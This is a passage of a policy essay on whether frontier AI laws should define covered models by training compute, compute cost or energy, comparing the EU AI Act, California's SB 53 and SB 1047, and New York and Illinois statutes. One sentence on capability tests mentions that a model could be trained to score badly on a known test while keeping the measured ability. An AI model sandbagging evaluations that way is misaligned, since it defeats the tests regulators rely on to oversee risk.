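# Cost, energy or compute: which unit should define frontier AI in law

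## Training compute, its price and its energy use

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Several governments have passed laws that place special duties on the companies building them, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. Each law must define which models and companies it covers. Most legislators have done this with a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some bills set a threshold in dollars, and energy is another possible unit. These units can be converted into one another, but the conversion rates change as chips become cheaper and more efficient, so the choice of unit affects which models and companies a law will cover a few years after it passes.

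### What training compute is

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. In training, computers run examples (usually text) through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time so that its predictions improve. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, mostly on numbers with a decimal point, called floating-point numbers. One arithmetic step on such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations in training.

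Total training compute, measured in FLOP, is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second. They differ in the same way as the distance a car travels and its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, an AI processor with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week at that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten years to reach 10^26, the two figures in current statutes.

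A developer can also calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use a common rule for language models, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data) and then by six. By this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. The rule covers the main training run, known as pre-training. Developers then refine the model in further rounds, and the EU and US state laws count those operations too, although Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave them out.

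### Why more compute has tended to give more capable models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers have repeatedly found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. A model with lower loss also tends to do better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm, because people can misuse it for more dangerous purposes and will rely on it more heavily. The argument for compute as a legal measure depends on these links between compute, loss, capability and risk. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but concede that each link is imperfect and that compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk.

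Mertens and colleagues measured how closely capability follows compute by comparing the training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With the developer and release period held constant, ten times the compute was associated with odds of a correct answer about 2.2 times as high, equivalent to the difference between scores of 50% and about 69%. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. The top models' compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, which outweighed everything else that developers improved.

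Below the frontier, the link between training compute and scores is much weaker. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and a single company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold. Some of the remaining variation comes from better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given level of capability requires, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that advances common to the whole field cut the requirement by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of their data. Researchers adjust training compute for such gains to compare models from different years, and call the result effective compute. By this estimate, 10^26 FLOP at the end of the period was equivalent to 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Compute is a poor way to rank smaller models, but a frontier law has to pick out only the top group, where the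 evidence for compute is strong.

### Why the number has to come early

A law could do without proxies and cover any model that shows dangerous abilities in tests. The EU AI Act partly takes this approach. Under *Article 51*, one ground for the heavier duties is that a model has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the developer may try to rebut that presumption.

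Tests alone come too late for some duties, because a full test needs a finished model. Heim and Koessler give the example of security against theft, which a developer needs during a large training run. According to the Act's preamble, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market. If the model is released open-source, safeguards are harder to apply by then because anyone can download it.

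Developers know their training compute much sooner. A large run can take tens of thousands of chips, which somebody has to reserve and pay for in advance. Under the preamble passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which relies on this early knowledge, a developer should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, even if training has not finished. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), likewise covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Technology advises the legislature on changes to the definitions, and has to aim for simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

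A dollar budget and a forecast of electricity use also exist before training begins, and a company knows last year's revenue. The need for an early number is therefore a reason to prefer any of these units to capability tests as a first filter, but it doesn't show which unit is best.

### The two jobs of a threshold

Legislators want a threshold to catch models that may be dangerous and to spare developers who could not bear the burden of compliance. Heim and Koessler call the properties of compute that serve these aims "risk-tracking" and "cost-tracking". California's legislature included both aims in its findings in SB 53, which refer to alerting policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

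A single number can do both jobs as long as only wealthy companies can afford the largest training runs. As chips get cheaper, however, smaller companies can also reach a fixed compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that in February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model past 10^26 FLOP, and it cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Better algorithms cause a different problem, because developers can use them to build equally capable models with less compute and so stay below the threshold.

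Heim and Koessler observe that rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, so that it keeps covering the same capabilities, while falling prices are a reason to raise it, so that it keeps exempting small developers. A single threshold cannot do both, so someone has to decide which goal takes priority.

Whether the law should cover a start-up that uses cheap chips to train a model with 10^26 FLOP depends on the law's main purpose. If the purpose is to catch dangerous models, the start-up's small budget is irrelevant, because its model may be as capable as one from a much richer company. If the purpose is to protect small developers, the law should leave the start-up alone. The main purpose also determines whether a fixed dollar threshold is defective. As hardware gets cheaper, a $100 million threshold exempts larger and larger training runs. A regulator worried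 about catastrophe would see this as a widening gap, while one worried about start-ups would welcome the stability. California's legislature leaned towards sparing small developers, at least for now. It found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation "may be needed at that time".

A legislature can also use a separate number for each of the two purposes. SB 53 combines a threshold for the model with a developer threshold, which is a minimum level of yearly company revenue or spending. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a full safety framework.

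A law can also combine a compute test with a cost test. Covering only models that meet both tests favours small developers, while covering models that meet either one brings more models under the law. New York's legislature at first paired its compute test with a minimum of $100 million in compute cost, but dropped the dollar figure in amendments of March 2026.

### How the units convert

A compute threshold is a legal line in FLOP. A cost threshold is a line on the money a developer spends on the compute for a training run, and an energy threshold is a line on the energy used in training or on the electrical power of the site. Two identities link them:

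FLOP = dollars × FLOP per dollar

FLOP = joules × FLOP per joule

The number of operations that one dollar buys is price-performance, and the number that one joule of energy performs is energy efficiency. The identities hold by definition, so everything of interest lies in the two rates. Both depend on the chip and on how well the developer uses it:

FLOP per dollar = (top speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) ÷ price of a chip-hour

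FLOP per joule = (top speed × utilisation) ÷ watts per chip

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The maximum speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits each number takes. Operations on numbers with fewer bits take less work, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers can typically perform about twice as many operations per second with them as with 16-bit ones.

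Most of the inputs for a worked example come from *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a 2024 estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. From Nvidia's data sheet, Clark derived a top speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the H100 chip with 8-bit numbers, which implies about 10^15 with 16-bit numbers. He assumed 40% utilisation and a bulk price of $2 per chip-hour. Both figures are plausible for that time. Clark noted that Google claimed about 46% utilisation for one of its large models, and Heim and Koessler used a price of $1.80, which they called "rather optimistic". The power figure below, 1.4 kilowatts per chip, is a working assumption meant to include the server, network and cooling.

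A chip running at 40% of 10^15 FLOP per second performs 4 × 10^14 operations each second, or 1.44 × 10^18 each hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours. These cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and use about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A developer with 100,000 such chips would finish in 29 days and draw 140 megawatts. This works out to 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and 2.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule.

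The same rates can convert a cost or energy threshold into an implied compute threshold, which is the amount of training compute it corresponds to at a given date. For a cost threshold of $100 million, the implied compute threshold is 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure rises over time because FLOP per dollar rises.

Clark's own results for 10^26 FLOP differ from this one, and the reasons are instructive.

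| Estimate for 10^26 FLOP | Top speed (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers (worked example) | 10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million |
| H100, 8-bit numbers (Clark) | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | 35 million | $69 million |
| A100, 16-bit numbers (Clark) | 3.12 × 10^14 | 60% | $0.80 | about 150 million | $119 million |

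The two H100 rows use the same chip at the same price and differ only in number format. Under a cost threshold of $100 million, the 16-bit run would count as frontier AI and the 8-bit run would not, although both involve 10^26 operations. Clark also multiplied his figure by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures, which raised the 8-bit run to $104 million, just over the threshold. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the final large run alone at about $70 million, excluding staff and any compute beyond pre-training. Whether a run crosses a dollar threshold therefore depends a good deal on which costs the statute requires developers to include.

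Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the amount of training compute among the criteria for that decision, and already allows estimated cost, training time and energy consumption to serve as indications of it.

### The laws and their units

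The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. President Trump's more recent order on frontier models contains no compute figure and, as Mondaq reports, leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency. State laws have kept the 10^26 figure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follow California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Both will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alerts *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

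The EU's threshold is ten times lower, or about $14 million of compute in the worked example. Clark predicted in 2024 that it would cover far more companies than its drafters expected, because many had already spent over $10 million on a training run.

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three criteria for the safety duties on large models: training compute above 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model must meet all three, and the duties fall on the developer that trained it. The rules also contain revenue figures, but these determine whether a foreign company must appoint a local representative.

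| Law | Line on the model | Revenue line for heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption) | None | In force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | $500 million a year | In force |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus state-of-the-art technology and broad potential impact | None | In force; fines generally deferred for at least a year |
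| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | $500 million a year | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | $500 million a year | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

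## The case for counting operations and reviewing the number

Most laws on frontier AI count operations, and much of the published reasoning for doing so comes from a small group of people. Heim and Koessler wrote their paper at GovAI, a research organisation for AI governance, and Heim also co-wrote two other detailed statements of the case. One, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), is by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, most of whom work at the Institute for Law & AI. The other, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), is by Erben, Negele and colleagues, who advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre as outside experts. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All three defend the design that the drafters of the 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act chose, in which the rules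 specify a number of operations and an agency can later change it.

### Why cheaper chips leave a model's risk unchanged

A model's abilities depend on how much compute went into its training and how good the training methods were, not on the price of the compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP for $139 million, the figure in the worked example above. Later, a second company follows the same recipe on chips that perform twice as many operations per dollar, and pays about $69 million. The two models have the same abilities, so someone could do the same harm with either.

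Heim and Koessler conclude that better price-performance does not change the risk from a model at a given compute threshold, only how many developers can afford to reach it. They make this point about revising compute thresholds, but it also counts against cost thresholds. If two companies used the same amount of compute and only the first paid more than $100 million for it, a threshold at that price would exempt the second, even though nobody in government had found its model safer. A compute threshold covers both companies until someone changes the number, and that person can be asked to explain the change.

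The argument concerns the risk each model poses. If falling prices let ten companies train a frontier model where only two could before, thieves have more models to steal and there are more developers who might be careless. On safety grounds alone, cheaper chips are no reason to relax the law and may be a reason to tighten it.

The argument also assumes that training methods stay the same. A compute threshold always refers to the same number of operations, but that number produces more capable models as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler accept this, and also that society may adapt. For example, a model that could help criminals break into computer systems is less dangerous once defenders have good models too. A dollar threshold allows more compute as chips get cheaper, and defences may improve over the same years, so the threshold could keep pace with falling risk. But this would be a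 coincidence, because nothing ties the price of chips to the quality of defences.

### The EU Act's reference to hardware efficiency

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary in light of technological developments, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Of these, only algorithmic improvements change what developers can achieve with a given number of operations. Heim and Koessler therefore find the reference to hardware ambiguous and suspect it reflects a misunderstanding. They still think regulators should consider hardware, but only because cheaper chips bring more developers within the law's scope.

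The phrase makes better sense if the Act is meant to cover a changing group of models. The same sentence of the Act says the amendments are meant to make the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, explains that the Commission may update the threshold so that it keeps singling out the most advanced models. Better chips help developers train larger models. Erben and colleagues reproduce an Epoch AI estimate that chip performance, the number of chips and the length of training runs contributed about equally to the growth in training compute since 2018. If the law is meant to cover whichever models are most advanced, hardware progress is a good reason to raise the threshold, because it increases the compute used to train those models. Heim and Koessler's criticism is right if the law is meant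 to cover a fixed level of risk. But they read the Act as referring to a changing group of models, so the drafters may have been less confused than the criticism suggests.

### The properties of compute

Pistillo and colleagues list six properties that make compute attractive to a regulator:

- It correlates with capability, and so with risk.
- Developers cannot train without it, and using less of it tends to produce a weaker model.
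- It is an objective quantity.
- Developers can estimate it before training.
- Outsiders can verify it afterwards.
- It costs enough to indicate what resources a developer has.

Heim and Koessler's list is nearly the same. Money also has several of these properties. Accountants can add up a budget before training, and spending is a more direct sign of a company's resources than operations are. The case for counting operations rather than dollars therefore rests mostly on the first two properties.

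Companies can't easily get under a compute threshold without losing capability, because compute is expensive and developers already try hard not to waste it. A company that trains less to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model, which matters little if the law misses it. Under a cost threshold, a company could find cheaper chips and train an equally capable model. Better algorithms do let developers use fewer operations without losing capability, but no company can produce such advances on demand.

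A developer might instead hide a large run by splitting it among several cloud companies. Heim and Koessler reply that each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and would have to coordinate them all without anyone noticing.

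Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's compute estimate becomes more reliable as training approaches. Three to twelve months ahead, the developer plans its data centres and has only a rough idea of the model's size. Two to six weeks ahead, small trial runs give it a more reliable figure. In the last days or weeks, it commits the hardware and can state the total with high confidence. Erben and colleagues would have it notify the Commission at this point, which gives regulators some advance warning but, they concede, little time to prepare.

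Researchers can count training operations from hardware records or from the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two counts differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Heim and Koessler think errors of this size matter little when training compute is growing by orders of magnitude. Such errors matter more for a developer close to the threshold, and there is still no standard method of counting.

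Outsiders could check the figure, but so far this is mostly theoretical. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and know which chips a customer used, so they could estimate the customer's total without seeing the model or its data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares three jurisdictions including the EU and the United States, found that all three rely on figures from developers. None has an independent technical means of checking those figures or of finding a run that a developer did not report. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud provider to confirm the total.

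### Compute as a first filter

Nobody in this group thinks that compute measures danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Heim and Koessler's compromise is to use compute for the first sorting and tests for the finer judgements.

In Heim and Koessler's scheme, general and sector-specific laws apply to every model. If a model is above the compute threshold, its developer must also notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous capabilities and, as a precaution, protect it against theft. The test results then determine which safeguards must stay in place, so a developer that shows its model to be safe enough could relax its security. Heim and Koessler compare the threshold with the many other crude cutoffs in law, such as the 3.5-ton limit above which certain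 vehicle rules apply. Such cutoffs are tolerable because they are easy to apply and people know in advance which side they are on.

Capability tests have neither advantage. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a test can reveal a capability but can hardly prove that a model lacks one. Slightly rewording a question can change the result. Evaluators have no standard method, so two competent teams could disagree about whether a law covers the same model. Developers could also train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability it measures. Thorough testing is expensive, which is hardest on small organisations and academics.

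*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends compute thresholds on competition grounds. It argues that without a compute filter, the law would have to require tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. This follows only if no other filter would work, and a legislature could, for example, choose which models to test based on the developer's spending. The piece responds that spending and user numbers track performance less well than compute does, but it gives no figures to support this.

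The 2023 executive order was close to the scheme Heim and Koessler recommend. Companies had to tell the government about planned models above the threshold, describe their security measures and share the results of adversarial tests. The order did not require them to run the tests or adopt the measures, but Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to lead them to do both. The EU AI Act goes further and requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce the risks and secure the models. Heim and Koessler would like the Act's codes of practice to vary these duties according to test results. California's SB 53 also has a second stage, but it depends on the developer's revenue rather than the model's capabilities.

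They allow one exception to the rule that compute should only be a filter. If a threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies, they are more willing to let it trigger substantive duties directly. Their example is a requirement for large cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

### Start-ups and falling prices

The obvious objection is that a fixed number of operations will not single out rich companies for long. Pistillo and colleagues report that two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, while more than 200 had done so by the time they wrote. Larger budgets and cheaper chips each explain part of that growth. If the same happens at 10^26, start-ups and university laboratories will eventually have to comply with rules that legislators wrote for the largest companies.

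Regulators would also have more models than they could assess. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007, so an agency could hardly have used them to decide how many staff to hire.

Heim and Koessler concede that these burdens might justify a higher threshold, but they reply that regulators who raise it for this reason "accept a higher level of risk for society". The newly exempt models are as dangerous as they were when the law covered them. A regulator may reasonably decide that sparing small developers is worth the extra risk, but it should make that decision openly. An agency that proposes to raise the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP has to defend the change, and critics can ask which models would become exempt. A fixed dollar threshold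 produces the same kind of exemption without a proposal that anyone can criticise.

How much safety is lost by raising the threshold depends on why it was originally set where it was. The drafters of the executive order set it at 10^26 FLOP, above every model known at the time, as a precaution against abilities nobody had yet seen. They had not found that models become dangerous at that point. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as regulators learn more. Transformer likewise recommends setting the line just above existing models, testing whatever crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous. Raising the threshold therefore sacrifices little safety if the models above 10^26 have passed good tests, but Heim and Koessler's warning applies in full if no one has tested them properly.

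Supporters of compute thresholds differ on how far to accommodate small developers. Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding a second criterion, such as the cost of compute. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Requiring both tests is a large concession, because it would exempt the second company in the example above for finding cheaper chips, a result that Heim and Koessler's argument counts against.

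Others prefer to keep a single number and raise it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the 10^26 figure over time so that it affects only a few systems. Erben and colleagues want the law to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the present threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would use up the regulator's limited capacity.

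### Two ways to update the number

A legislature can write a fixed number into law and let a regulator revise it, or it can write a formula that moves the number automatically. The executive order and the EU Act both took the first approach. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis". The EU Act lets the Commission adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, which the Commission says could change the value or add thresholds.

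A regulator who revises the number has to weigh developments that support raising it against others that support lowering it. The table applies Heim and Koessler's reasoning to four of these developments.

| Development | Risk from a model at the threshold | Developers able to reach the threshold | Argument for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | Unchanged | More | Up, to reduce burdens, at the price of more risk |
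| Better training methods | Higher | Possibly more | Down, to keep covering the same capabilities; or up, to reduce burdens on small developers |
| Better defences in society | Lower | Unchanged | Up |
| Good evidence that models at the threshold are safe | Lower than regulators feared | Unchanged | Up |

A formula could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, without action by the regulator, for example by setting it at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If a company then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover models between the old and new thresholds.

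Erben and colleagues see several drawbacks. Developers would find it hard to plan because their legal duties would depend on a rival's next model. Leading companies could time or shape their disclosures to move the threshold. The formula would also not account for better algorithms. Basing it on the general trend in training compute rather than a single run would make it harder to manipulate but would not solve this last problem.

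Using a formula also removes much of compute's appeal. The threshold no longer has a fixed physical meaning, because it marks a model's position relative to the leading model. Models that the law covered last year become exempt without any finding that they are safe, much as they would under a dollar threshold. Heim and Koessler don't reject formulas, but they insist that regulators should be able to override them.

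Some researchers would avoid most revisions by writing the threshold in effective compute, such as 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now. Researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use, developers would know a model's effective compute only after training it, and publishing the figure could reveal a company's technical advances to its rivals.

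This leaves the problem of getting someone to revise a fixed number. Heim and Koessler want regulators to examine it at least every couple of months. Erben and colleagues suggest formal reviews twice a year and tentatively favour a permanent expert body that watches developments in between. Even six months is a long gap. Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year, so the largest runs roughly double between reviews, and a regulator aiming at the leading models would have to set the number with that growth in mind. A permanent body could react faster, but it would need more expert staff and would give developers less warning of changes.

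Pistillo and colleagues advise the US Congress to use clear terms when it grants the power to revise the threshold, because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress could also let an agency put a new number into effect before taking public comments. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey of federal agencies that found officials were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a definite interval, such as "at least every X years". Neither the executive order nor Article 51(3) of the EU Act set a definite interval, and the EU's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

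## The case for a dollar threshold on the training run

A dollar threshold keeps exempting small developers even if no agency revises it. A start-up that can't afford $100 million of compute today probably won't be able to in five years, however many more operations that sum buys by then. In 2024 and 2025, legislators in several American states wrote bills with a cost threshold, usually alongside a compute threshold. Only New York's cost threshold was signed into law, and the state has since removed it.

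### What dollars do well

Cheaper chips do little to lower the cost of a safety plan, an outside audit or the lawyers to check both. A developer that has just spent $100 million on one training run can absorb these costs, but they could take a large share of a start-up's budget. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests cost thresholds if the worry is that rules will keep new competitors out, because such thresholds can limit regulation to models that require a lot of capital. American law already contains many exemptions set in dollars. The report cites, for example, the Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping duties.

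A dollar threshold also makes it easy for small companies to tell that they fall below it. The founder of a company that has raised $20 million knows, without counting operations, that it has not bought $100 million of compute. Supporters of California's SB 1047 relied on this in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which said that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties. The blogger thezvi likewise opened *Guide to SB 1047*, a long account of the bill, with its dollar figures, presenting them as the one thing a worried developer needed to know.

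A cost threshold also roughly corrects a technical problem with counting operations. A compute threshold counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although the 8-bit operation does less work and costs about half as much. A cost threshold gives the 8-bit operation about half the weight, and the statute doesn't have to mention number formats. This weighting is accurate only to the extent that price reflects usefulness. If developers can train an equally capable model with 8-bit numbers, the threshold could miss a model that is just as dangerous because it was cheaper to train.

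### How SB 1047 acquired its cost test

SB 1047, which passed the California Senate on 21 May 2024 (Orrick, 2024), originally had no dollar threshold. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the earlier text covered any model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and also any model with capabilities similar to those that 10^26 FLOP would have produced in 2024. Under the second clause, the bill would have covered smaller and smaller training runs as algorithms improved.

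The Assembly's version of 5 June removed the capability clause and added a cost test. To meet the definition, a new model had to use more than 10^26 FLOP, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The table shows the definition's four main versions.

| Version of SB 1047 | Test for a new model | Fine-tuning that made the fine-tuner responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the Senate, May 2024 | 10^26 FLOP or similar capability | No fixed amount |
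| Amended text of 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million | More than 25% of the original model's compute |
| Committee proposal of 18 June 2024 | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Final text, August 2024 | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million |

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. One company might release a model and another might then change it substantially, so the bill treated a heavily fine-tuned model as a new covered model and made the company that fine-tuned it responsible for it.

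The bill also required the developer to make a reasonable assessment of the cost, using average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training. This avoided relying on each company's own accounts, though the bill did not specify which prices to average. The 5 June version had used prices "at the time of training". Fixing them at the start let a developer know before a long run whether the bill would apply.

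From 2026, the $100 million and $10 million figures would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. This made sense if the aim was to exempt companies of a constant size, because inflation raises wages and legal fees. To keep covering the same training runs, the legislature would have had to index the figures to the price of compute, which would have lowered them.

The bill also used the cost of compute to cap fines. For the more serious violations, a court could fine a developer up to 10% of the market cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The maximum fine for a first offence involving the $139 million run in the worked example would have been about $14 million. A developer that later trained an equally dangerous model on cheaper chips would have faced a smaller maximum fine, if the bill still covered the model.

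### A figure that only the legislature could change

The June committee proposal gave a state agency the power to update the compute figures from 2027, and the final bill kept this power. The agency had to review those figures every year, and its regulations needed the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. It could not change the dollar figures, so start-ups did not have to trust a future regulator to keep them outside the bill. The analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), presented this limit as a safeguard against expansion of the bill's scope, because the $100 million threshold "cannot be altered except by future legislative action".

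The committee's staff acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold if the compute for a 10^26-operation model came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harms. Critical harms under the bill included mass casualties from biological weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

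The fixed dollar figure restricted the agency more than the analysis acknowledged. The staff justified the updating power partly by saying that the definition would need to change if a 10^25 FLOP model one day proved dangerous. But in the worked example, a training run of that size costs only about $14 million. Even if the agency had lowered its compute figure to 10^25, the cost test would still have exempted every model below 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The agency could raise the compute figure to exempt more models, but it could lower the effective threshold only slightly, and not at all once chips became a little cheaper.

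The $10 million test for fine-tuning had a similar effect. At the worked example's prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million, so any developer that met the compute test would also have met the cost test. The dollar figure would have mattered only if prices fell by about three-quarters or the agency lowered the compute figure, which it had good reason to do. The committee's analysis compared the 13 trillion tokens OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4 with the roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning that the company said could begin to change its models' behaviour. If so little training can make a safe model unsafe, a $10 million minimum excludes nearly all the fine-tuning that might worry a regulator.

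The drafters also put the $10 million figure in the definition of a "covered model derivative", a modified copy for which the original developer remained responsible. Read literally, the final text included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A cheaply altered copy would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. A court might have rejected this reading, since it would have left the most common kind of modification outside the law.

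### Reactions to the change, and the veto

thezvi supported the bill and blamed industry lobbying for the amendment. The post's main complaint was about the word "and" between the two tests. Jack Clark's estimates had already put 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million or less, and thezvi expected the price to fall below that figure within the year. From then on, any model that passed the cost test would have passed the compute test as well, so the 10^26 figure would do nothing. A bill that had been due to become stricter with better algorithms would instead become looser with cheaper chips.

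The same post conceded that critics could no longer credibly say the bill would burden academics or small businesses. It also conceded that the practical loss might be small, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. A company spending that sum in 2026 would be training a model weaker than ones already on the market, and could probably have claimed the bill's "limited duty exemption". The exemption let developers avoid most duties if they could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capabilities.

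The June committee proposal removed that exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that developers had to claim it before training a model, and so before they could test the model. The committee also saw little sense in fully exempting some models the bill treated as risky. Without the exemption, the cost test became the main protection for a company that trained a large but unremarkable model on cheap chips. The analysis for the hearing still listed trade associations as opponents, including the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The objections it quoted from the Chamber of Commerce were about duties and liability, not about which companies the bill would cover.

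Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He found it too stringent and too uniform, according to the press article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. He then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Inside Global Tech, 2025). The group warned against using any cost measure alone, whether compute or money. It thought training compute might still be the most attractive of these measures, partly because monetary cost is hard to calibrate across developers. The same run can appear at very different costs in the accounts of a company that owns its chips and one that rents them at retail prices. SB 1047's market-price rule was meant to address this problem, but the report does not discuss whether the rule would have worked.

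California considered a dollar threshold again in 2025 but dropped it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysis, written for an April hearing, describes a bill that applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of compute, with no figure in FLOP. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a later version that had replaced the dollar figure with 10^26 FLOP. The legislature then moved the protection for smaller companies to a revenue threshold.

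### New York's three cost tests

New York's RAISE Act started with SB 1047's formula. The State Senate's March 2025 text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by knowledge distillation from such a model. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. A threshold on the compute or cost of ordinary training would not cover the smaller model.

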